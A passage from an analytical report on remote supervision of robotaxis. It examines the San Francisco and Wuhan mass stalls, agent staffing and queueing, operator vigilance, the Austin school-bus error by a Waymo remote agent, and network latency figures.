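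Suspending the service did not quickly clear the roads. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars already on the street had to park or drive back, some of them presumably through more dark junctions. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had manually retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had moved two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but the city recorded emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

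The city was careful about how much to blame on the robotaxis. Its staff keep records to run emergency services, not to assess driverless cars, so they probably missed many incidents. They also could not cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had told the regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Both descriptions may be accurate, but even a few obstructions matter to people waiting for an ambulance.

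### Why the agents fell behind

The surge in requests must be part of the explanation, as Waymo says, but the published numbers don't make clear why requests piled up. Waymo says that cars ask for confirmation only occasionally. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed one within two hours, the resulting 3,500 requests an hour, at 30 seconds each, would have kept about 29 agents busy. Two months later, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty, serving every city.

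So something else was probably going on. Requests may have come in much sharper bursts than this, or taken far longer than 30 seconds to handle in heavy traffic. Cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction. Fewer agents may have been free because some were arranging retrievals. Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests, the handling time or the number of staff on duty, so an outsider can't tell which of these mattered most.

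Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. When there are more requests than staff can handle, a bad system for sorting, assigning and reassigning them could produce "spiraling delays" beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith had seen such systems across the industry. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing, because it can't move until the one in front does. Handling requests in the order they arrive, or treating each car as a separate problem, is therefore the wrong approach in a jam.

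Smith called this speculation. He also guessed that the outage might have cut off wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected their agents' recommendations. Waymo mentioned neither possibility in its later account.

Philip Koopman similarly told Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that it looked like an "operational management failure", because the company had built cars that stop and request help when their software is uncertain, but had too few people to respond when many cars did so at once. Missy Cummings, whose work on drone operators appears above, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

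### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The second mass stoppage was worse for passengers. The Chinese internet company Baidu had more than 1,000 Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, and cars began stopping at 8.57 p.m. on a Tuesday, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which also reported minor collisions. Police said that more than 100 cars had stopped and that nobody was hurt, according to AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

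Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger, called Luka, told Bloomberg that his car stopped on an expressway and that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car (*Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, Insurance Journal, 2026). After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out, but by then he had been inside for nearly two hours.

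A different passenger had an easier time, according to the passenger's account repeated in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car stopped just after a turn, and a message on its screen told the passenger to stay belted in and expect staff within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An agent answered in well under a minute, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Another person pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

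These passengers were able to make 20 phone calls, judge the traffic and argue with an agent, which a child or a person with dementia might not have managed.

That night, police blamed a system fault. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their fallback of stopping where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this, and FintecDaily reported in September that the company had still not published the cause or its fixes.

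If the cars did lose contact, the number of remote operators hardly mattered. Even with one operator for every three cars, the old Chinese ratio, they would have had no view from the cars. The work moved to the telephone lines and road crews, and there were too few of both for a hundred stranded cars. In San Francisco the link apparently held and the agents were overloaded, and a company that prepared only for an overload would not be ready for a lost connection.

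The consequences lasted for months. Apollo Go stopped all service in Wuhan the day after the outage, and China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Some cities have since resumed issuing them after a safety review, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Apollo Go's cars returned to outlying parts of Wuhan in August, but users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

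### Reducing the number of requests

Waymo's main remedy has been to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information, so they send fewer requests about dead traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights.

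When agents are near their limit, a small drop in requests can shorten waits considerably. In the example with ten agents, cutting requests by about 5%, from 1,140 an hour to 1,080, reduces the average wait from 50 seconds to 20. But each request was also a safety check, and Waymo has removed it when junctions are most chaotic. The change is worthwhile if agents nearly always said yes, but Waymo's filing does not show how often they told cars to hold back.

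The fix also helps only with power cuts. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic. Knowing which lights were out would not have helped, and a remote agent can't recharge a battery. The city is concerned about an earthquake, which could take out lights, roads and phone networks together.

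A more general solution is a car that can move out of the way by itself when no remote operator responds. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. In his view, a car that stops in a live lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for help, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would similarly require a driverless car to act sensibly by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

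### Adding staff and withdrawing cars

Extra staff greatly reduce waits on a busy evening but help little when many requests arrive at once. In the example, an eleventh agent would cut the average wait at 1,140 requests an hour from 50 seconds to 11. If 800 requests arrived simultaneously, adding that agent would cut the time to clear them only from 40 minutes to 36.

Reserve staff also have to be able to start work quickly. In San Francisco, service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged, so someone called in from home might well have logged on too late. Jain told the city's elected supervisors that Waymo forecasts demand in detail and can add agents to match, but forecasts are least useful for unexpected events. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, could not tell the hearing how many people the company had added for surges. A shared pool of agents can provide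 help quickly because agents can drop routine work elsewhere, but cars in other cities then wait longer.

Withdrawing cars reduces requests if the company does it early, since any car on the road at 5 p.m. could send a request at 6 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own depots had lost power, and it kept offering rides for nearly three more hours. Its new alert should allow an earlier decision, but it works by detecting a rise in requests, so a queue may already be forming when it triggers. A sensible rule might be to start withdrawing cars when a large power cut is confirmed, whether or not agents are busy.

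Withdrawing service also harms passengers. Someone who can't drive or walk far may especially need a ride home when the trains have stopped and the lifts are out. A company could stop taking new bookings but finish the trips in progress, which would strand fewer people than ordering every car to park.

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked state regulators to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, rehearse it with them if they ask, and update it as the fleet grows. It also asked for data on the number, duration and location of stops. The argument for tying plans to fleet size is strong, because the staff needed to handle a sudden surge of requests rises in proportion to the number of cars, so a plan that was ample for 800 cars could fail badly with several thousand.

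### Ranking vehicles by need

When there are more requests than agents, the company can choose whom to answer first. Take ten agents again, with 1,140 requests an hour, one in ten of them urgent. If urgent requests go to the front of the queue, they wait less than three seconds on average, while the others wait about 55 seconds instead of 50. The total waiting time stays the same. Few other remedies help the people in most danger so much while delaying everyone else so little, but this one depends on knowing which requests are urgent.

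Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, built software that ranks cars' plans by urgency. Each car sends a message listing nearby lanes, nearby objects and their expected movements, and its planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, roughly 1/625 the size of the camera images it replaces. A language model on a central computer then writes a short explanation of the scene for the operator and scores the urgency of the car's plan from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan should get 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and an immediately dangerous one 10.

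To train and test the model, the researchers took recorded drives and replaced some of the human drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as one that sped up where the driver had held a steady speed. Another AI model drafted a score for each plan, and people checked and corrected it. The researchers counted a failure whenever FleetAgent's score was lower than the human-checked one, or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed on 12.12% of the test cases, compared with 13.63% for GPT-4o, which worked from a written description of the same scenes.

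That is a modest lead, and a 12% error rate is high for a system that decides who waits. In a fleet of 829 cars, it would mean about 100 wrong scores. The rate also combines false alarms, which waste half a minute of an agent's time, with missed emergencies, which may be fatal. Each response took about 4.4 seconds on a single processor, which is quick enough if the alternative is waiting several minutes. But Peng and colleagues tested the system only on recorded data, with no operators, so nobody knows yet whether its scores would help an agent choose better.

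In a blackout, the scores might not separate the cars. A car waiting at a dark junction is safe but inefficient, so hundreds of them could score about 5, including one with an ambulance behind it if its message did not identify that vehicle. The message also contains nothing about the cabin, so a car parked neatly at the kerb with an unconscious passenger inside could score 0.

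## How reliably do remote supervisors notice and judge?

Remote supervisors can fail even with a good connection and enough time. Someone watching for trouble may miss it because their attention has faded, while someone called in to answer a question may misread the scene because seconds earlier they were looking at another street or at nothing in particular. These failures need different remedies, since a break helps a tired watcher but a supervisor who has just connected needs to know what is happening on the street.

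### Missing rare events

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He built a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were easy to see, but people missed more of them as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

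Performance on monitoring tasks falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, a study of attention in partially automated cars. The decline is more likely when the task is long and undemanding and the signals are rare. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which tested air traffic controllers, cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work.

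It is unclear how well these figures apply to emergencies. Mackworth's double jumps came every few minutes, whereas someone watching the inside of robotaxis might work for weeks without seeing a passenger collapse, which should make them more likely to miss one. But an unconscious passenger stays slumped on the seat, so the watcher gets several chances to notice, while a double jump is over in a second.

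Hospital staff who watch heart traces for a whole shift do the job closest to Mackworth's vigilance task. Robotaxi agents largely avoid the problem of sustained watching as long as they only answer requests, but they would face it if a company also told them to monitor passengers.

### Too little work and too much

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that a task like watching a quiet screen is too easy. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes this account, in which people with too little to do become underaroused and their attention drifts. Automating part of the driving can have this effect on the person who remains responsible for it.

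A different explanation is that watching is exhausting, because the watcher has to keep concentrating with nothing on the screen to hold their attention. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists both dull tasks and sustained high workload among the causes of fatigue researchers have studied, along with long hours, rare events and poor displays. Whatever the cause, fatigued people are easily distracted, become drowsy, and tend to start doing something else.

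The disagreement affects how the job should be designed. If supervisors are bored, an employer should give them more to do, but if they are worn out, more work will make things worse and they need shorter spells at the screen. The same person could be bored at one point in a shift and worn out at another.

Companies also have a financial reason to give operators other work during the quiet periods. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who waits, receives a notification and then assesses the situation. One stressed that remote driving is profitable only if operators use the waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet.

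This arrangement would probably keep operators awake, but it combines both kinds of failure in one job. Operators would be thinking about something else when each request arrived. While they handled it, nobody would be monitoring the other cars, and any passengers who depended on that monitoring would lose its protection.

### Reading an unfamiliar street

Situation awareness means knowing what is present in a scene, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds it up throughout a journey. By the time a school bus puts out its stop arm, the driver has usually seen it slow down and noticed children waiting on the pavement. A remote agent may connect after the arm is already out, and has to work out the situation from a screen.

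Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that remote operation differs enough from ordinary driving to need its own training, equipment and rules. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend asking remote drivers about the car's speed and the slope of the road, because they are not in the car to feel either.

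*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) examined what people notice in a remote scene. The researchers showed ten people eight videos from motorways, country roads, residential streets and A roads. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers avoided set questions because asking "Did you see the cyclist?", for example, would reveal that there was a cyclist. With ten participants, the study catalogues what people mention but does not estimate how often they are wrong.

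Research is harder on real roads because the standard method is to freeze the scene and question the operator, which isn't safe while they are driving in traffic. Linkov and Vanžura suggest using eye trackers and expert observers instead. These can show that an operator looked at a bus, but the operator may still not have noticed that its lights were flashing.

Researchers are also trying to replace some of the sensations that remote operators lack. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which hazards appeared at eight positions around a ground vehicle or at 14 positions, across three heights, around an aircraft. Participants received the information on screens, through a wearable vibrating device, or both ways, then reported what they had perceived and how hard the task had been. A vibration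 could direct an operator's attention to the right place, but the operator would still have to work out what is there.

Remote drivers improve considerably with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) identifies the first 200 km as the critical learning period. Safety drivers in the vehicles had to intervene significantly less once the remote drivers had covered about 500 km, which takes about 20 hours at an average of 25 km/h. Harsh braking was among the most frequent problems, but drivers who had covered more than 2,000 km said their style had become more controlled.

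An agent who only answers questions gains experience more unevenly. They might see blocked lanes every day but a loading school bus only once a month, so 20 hours at the desk could include no practice with school buses, where the agent's answer matters most. Waymo's training partly makes up for this by having agents respond to recordings of real events.

### Several vehicles at once

Few studies have varied the number of road vehicles that one person has to help. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) did so in a simulator, where 23 participants guided between one and four automated cars through roadworks on a fast road. All the cars in a trial requested help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them through. The cars still controlled their speed and avoided collisions by themselves.

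Participants used three methods. They drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points for the software to join, or chose from paths the software suggested. After each trial they rated their workload on a 20-point scale. Ten times a second, the software also recorded how far each car had strayed from the middle of its lane, and it added up these distances.

| Cars requesting help | Workload rating | Total lane deviation | Deviation divided by number of cars |
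|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 168 | 168 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 355 | 178 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 566 | 189 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 686 | 171 |

The total deviation quadrupled between one car and four, mainly because there were more cars. Each car strayed only slightly more when the operator had others to supervise. A second measure, which averaged the deviation at each point along the route, rose by about a quarter between one car and four. Delay was the larger problem. Cars waited longer with nobody working on them, and participants left more requests unresolved when the two minutes ran out, especially when they had to draw the paths.

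Average workload was 9.7 when participants drew paths and 6.1 when they chose from suggestions, a difference nearly as large as that between four cars and one. A company's figure for vehicles per person is therefore incomplete without a description of what the person has to do.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked mostly at the car they were guiding. When there were several requests, they spent more than a quarter of their time looking at a side panel that showed a second car. They hardly looked at the list of waiting requests. One participant asked for a display that would switch to the most urgent case automatically. Another wanted to be able to reverse the cars, which had been possible all along, so people under pressure evidently miss things on the control panel as well as on the road.

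The experiment doesn't establish that one person can look after four robotaxis. The participants were 24 years old on average, played video games for about 13 hours a week and had never controlled vehicles remotely. Professionals might do better, but they would also face network delay, which the simulator lacked and which would make the work harder. Guiding a car through 600 metres of roadworks takes much longer than answering a typical Waymo request, and four simultaneous requests are more typical of a bad moment in a power cut than of an ordinary hour.

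Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events. Participants complained that they lacked an all-round view and could not tell when the truck was ready to take over again. These complaints are useful to designers, but the study used ten trucks throughout, so it cannot show whether monitoring five trucks would have been safer.

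The belief that advising a car remotely is mentally easier than driving it remotely needs more testing. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presented an interface for giving cars high-level commands, but its designers still planned to test whether it improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load compared with remote driving.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented error by a remote assistant happened on a Monday morning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

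At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction, and the law required traffic to stop. It was light, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it, but there was no crash.

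The Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) attributes the Waymo's query to the passing traffic. The NTSB gives the order of events but not that explanation. Five human drivers broke the same law within a short time, but unlike the Waymo, none of them had consulted a trained person first.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have seen the bus but not its arms, or looked at the lights between flashes. They may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading. Each would be a failure in a different part of situation awareness and would call for a different remedy.

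The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the agent worked in Michigan rather than the Philippines, and Waymo's American centres have its faster connections. Four cars passed the bus before the agent replied, so even a picture that was a second old should have shown the bus loading. We would need error rates from each centre to tell whether overseas agents make more mistakes in general.

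The public knows about this case largely because the bus had exterior cameras. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a car do it. On 3 February, Markey had asked Waymo for details of any crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and withheld the details as confidential. Motional answered that it had had no such crashes or near misses.

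Waymo had an earlier problem with school buses, which had a different cause. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, explains that its cars would stop for a bus and then set off too early. After an update in August 2025, a software feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction that should move. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The January error came eight weeks later, and the software fix would not have corrected the agent's answer.

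Two days after that error, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB is also investigating this incident but does not mention a remote agent in its account.

Neither federal inquiry has finished. By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause for the January incident, and Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began. In November NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither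 article reports how many of the violations involved a remote agent.

### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

Companies respond to concerns about remote agents' mistakes by saying that their vehicles check the advice. Zoox wrote in its letter to Markey that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Motional said its car will not proceed if it detects an object in its path, whatever the agent suggests. Waymo said its software is designed to reject unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this in every release. Tesla was less explicit, and mostly described limits on when and how fast its operators can move a car.

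These assurances are credible when the danger is an object the car can detect. In Waymo's example, an agent suggests a route and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to cross it. The car's sensor data is more recent than the agent's information, so it is reasonable for the software to overrule the agent.

In Austin, by contrast, the car sent the question because its software had not determined whether the bus was loading, so it had no firm conclusion to check the agent's answer against. Waymo's specific promise concerns path suggestions, which enter at the planning stage. The answer about the bus entered earlier, at the sensing stage, and changed the information the software used to plan. Once the software was treating the bus as inactive, driving past was a reasonable plan, and a check on the plan would have found nothing wrong. The warning from Shi and colleagues about objects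 wrongly reported as harmless applies equally to a bus wrongly reported as inactive.

The law makes drivers stop for a loading school bus because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake. Waymo's recall report says that the sensors for detecting pedestrians remained fully functional when its cars passed school buses, so the cars could still have braked for a child, but perhaps not in time. On 23 January, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Braking reduced the force of the collision, but only a car that had already stopped would have avoided it.

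Software could do better by weighing an agent's answer against its own evidence. Suppose that agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are on. That figure is invented, since no company publishes one. The chance that the signals are on after the agent has said "No" is then:

chance = (*p* × 0.01) ÷ (*p* × 0.01 + (1 − *p*) × 0.99)

Here *p* is the software's estimate, before it asked, of the chance that the signals were on. If *p* was 50%, the agent's "No" lowers that chance to 1%. If *p* was 90%, the same answer leaves a chance of about 8%, which is far too high for driving past a bus full of children. The car should then stay where it is and ask again.

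Waymo says that its system decides whether to use or reject advice, so it may already weigh an agent's answer against the car's own confidence. The NTSB's account does not include how confident the car was before it asked. If it was nearly certain that the bus was loading, the software gave the agent's answer too much weight. If it could not tell, only a correct answer from the agent would have helped, however the software weighted it.

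### Preventing each kind of mistake

Breaks help people who watch continuously, but the usual schedules may keep them at the screen too long. May Mobility's 75-minute stints are sensible for people who answer questions, but for someone watching for rare events, most of the decline in attention would happen in the first 15 minutes. Keeping watchers at their sharpest would mean replacing them about every 15 minutes, which would require frequent handovers.

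It would often be better to have software raise an alarm and a person check it, so that the person doesn't have to spot the problem first. Messages that combine sound and pictures may also help to hold attention, judging by the title of the study of partially automated driving. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive operators. None of these measures would obviously have helped the agent in Michigan, who was answering a direct question and may have been wide awake.

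Replaying video addresses that agent's difficulty more directly. Waymo's agents can rewind the footage, and in Austin this could have shown what the bus had been doing before the question came in. The NTSB does not say whether the agent rewound it. Rewinding takes time, and Waymo measures agents on handling time as well as correctness. A company could remove the time target for questions about school buses, railway crossings and other situations where a wrong answer could kill someone.

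The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" also combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. An agent who is sure of the first part may answer before checking the second. Separate questions would make both checks explicit, and asking the agent to mark the stop arms on the picture would require them to look for the arms. The agent should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which would keep the car stationary.

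A second opinion adds little work if the company reserves it for dangerous questions. If 2% of requests went to two agents, the total number of answers would rise by 2%. When one agent was wrong, the other often would be too, because both would see the same unclear video and read the same ambiguous question. Two agents who are each wrong once in 100 times would therefore both be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent. To reduce shared errors, the second agent should not see the first one's answer, and should preferably have another camera view or the replay.

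*Guiding, not Driving* raises the possibility of asking the passenger, who may see something the remote operator cannot, but warns that children and people who are ill or drunk may not be able to make safe decisions. The Austin car had no passenger to ask.

The simplest remedy would have been to default to caution. A car that is unsure whether a school bus is loading can wait until the bus folds in its stop arms or drives away, which usually takes a minute or two. Proceeding wrongly could kill a child, so even a small chance of error outweighs the delay.

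That rule does not suit every question. A traffic light may be out for hours, and the stationary Waymos in San Francisco held up an ambulance. Waiting is a good default when the uncertainty will soon clear up and the car is not blocking anyone who urgently needs to pass. Otherwise, the car should at least move out of the way before it waits.

A company can also avoid some of these questions. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them, or put safety drivers in the cars. Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have inconvenienced some passengers, perhaps including some who cannot drive, but that seems a modest burden while the company was still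 working out what had gone wrong.

Companies respond differently to mistakes. Waymo retrains the agent before restoring their certification. May Mobility counsels the agent and recreates the event as a training simulation. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. Aurora's approach is the most promising for a case like Austin's, because retraining one agent doesn't change the question other agents see on the screen. If that question misled one careful person, it will probably mislead another.

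## How much delay can remote supervision tolerate?

A supervisor who judges a scene correctly can still act too late. A delay of a third of a second is enough to spoil a remote driver's steering at ordinary speeds, while an agent advising a stopped car can often take ten seconds to respond without doing much harm.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a child steps out in front of a remotely driven car. The camera has to record the child, which may mean waiting for the next frame. The car's computer compresses the video, the mobile network carries it, and a computer at the operator's desk decodes and displays it. The operator sees the child and decides to brake, and the command travels back to the car. The times below are invented, but plausible for a good connection.

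| Stage | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35 ms | 0.5 m |
| Encoding | 35 ms | 0.5 m |
| Network, car to operator | 120 ms | 1.7 m |
| Decoding and display | 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| Human decision | 700 ms | 9.7 m |
| Command return | 70 ms | 1.0 m |
| Total | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |

A driver sitting in the car would also need the 700 milliseconds to react. Being remote adds the other 300 milliseconds, during which the car travels 4.2 metres, about its own length. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, it would travel 1.3 metres in that time.

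If the operator was busy and took ten seconds to respond, the car would travel 139 metres at 50 km/h. A faster network would barely shorten that distance. A moving car therefore needs either a remote driver who is already watching the road or software that can avoid the child by itself.

### Steering a car and answering its questions

Delay affects steering more than it affects a single emergency stop, because a driver corrects the steering all the time. If a car is drifting towards the kerb at half a metre per second, 300 milliseconds of added delay lets it drift another 15 centimetres before the correction takes effect. The operator, seeing no response, may turn the wheel further, and the car is then heading too far the other way by the time the picture catches up. An operator can avoid this by making a small correction and waiting to see the result, but that works only in places like a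 car park, not in traffic.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing *Teleoperation*, a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The figure is a useful warning but a poor safety limit, because the effect of a delay depends on speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Markey's staff also do not specify whether the 300 milliseconds is a one-way delay or the whole loop from camera to brakes. They compare it with the companies' one-way figures, although a remote driver has to cope with the whole loop.

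Remote assistance is less sensitive to latency because the car's software keeps driving. Suppose a request takes five seconds to answer, which would fit Waymo's "matter of seconds". Moving the agent from the Philippines to the United States would shorten the round trip by about 200 milliseconds, or 4% of the wait. A clearer on-screen question or a shorter queue could easily save more.

Latency can make an agent's answer out of date. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the answer reaches the car at least half a second after the scene it is based on. A child running at three metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that half-second. The car's own sensors should detect the child whatever the agent has said. They are less help if the car has asked about something it cannot interpret, such as a school bus's signals, and the signals change just after the agent answers.

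Hans and Walter hypothesize that remote assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay than remote driving, so it copes better with a patchy network. In their account, an assistant cannot take over a moving vehicle, so the car must first stop, which can interrupt traffic. A remote driver could take over before the car reaches the difficulty. Hans works for Vay, a remote-driving company, and the comparison contains no measurements. The trade-off is still real, because stopping avoids some of the dangers of delay but sometimes leaves the car in other people's way.

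### The companies' figures

Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. The table combines their letters with later correspondence between the companies and his staff.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not given |
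| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Tesla's omission matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows its remote staff to drive. Latency matters less for Aurora because its trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers.

The figures may not all measure the same thing. In its letter, Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, which might exclude delays from the camera and the screen. Nuro described its "total delay" as a few hundred milliseconds, which might include them. A company could therefore report a latency of 150 milliseconds while its agents see a picture that is noticeably older than that.

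Markey objects to Waymo's overseas centres partly because, he argues, greater distance raises the risk of lag. Waymo told him in February that "network distance" matters much more than physical distance. As evidence, it wrote that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff later replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this argument, because its latency is two-thirds higher overseas.

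Both are partly right. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, a small part of a 150-millisecond median. The Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 milliseconds, more than half of the gap between Waymo's two figures. But Motional's agents work in Las Vegas, and its video takes longer to reach them than Waymo's takes to cross the Pacific. Distance matters, but a company can lose more time in its own video system or on the mobile network.

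An extra 100 milliseconds each way would be a strong reason to object to overseas staff if they drove the cars, but it matters little when they are answering questions that take seconds to answer. Waymo reserves even its unused 2 mph recovery tool for specially trained staff in the United States.

Markey's staff have a stronger complaint that each company sets its own latency threshold. They found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A regulator could instead ask how long the slowest 1% of requests take, from when the car sends the request to when it receives the advice. That would include time spent in a queue, and companies would find it harder to improve their results by measuring only the fastest part of the system.

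After a collision, a Waymo car's request for confirmation should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds. The car should pull over with or without the confirmation, so the passenger's immediate safety does not depend on that speed. The operator's actions over the next few minutes probably matter more.

### Uneven delay and missing pictures

Average latency doesn't show how slow a connection can get. Waymo's median leaves out how long the slower half of its transmissions take, and May Mobility's worst-case delay is more than three times its usual one. A remotely driven car at 50 km/h would travel 1.9 metres during a 140-millisecond delay and 6.9 metres during a 500-millisecond delay.

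An operator can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is constant, but if it keeps changing, so does how early they need to steer. Software can smooth the delay by holding back the faster pictures to match the slower ones, but the operator then always works with older pictures. That could be worthwhile at walking pace but much less so on a fast road.

Lost frames can also leave the operator with an outdated view of the road. At 15 frames per second, a new picture arrives every 67 milliseconds, so losing ten in a row leaves the operator without a new one for about two-thirds of a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than nine metres in that time. The screen may continue to show the last picture, and a frozen view of an empty road looks much like a live one. A display should therefore show the age of the picture or turn grey when frames stop arriving. Slowing the car automatically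 would be better, because the operator might not notice the warning.

### Judging distance through a camera

Remote drivers hit obstacles even when the link is fast. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people remotely drove a car-sized electric vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park. The video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, although the researchers did not measure the total.

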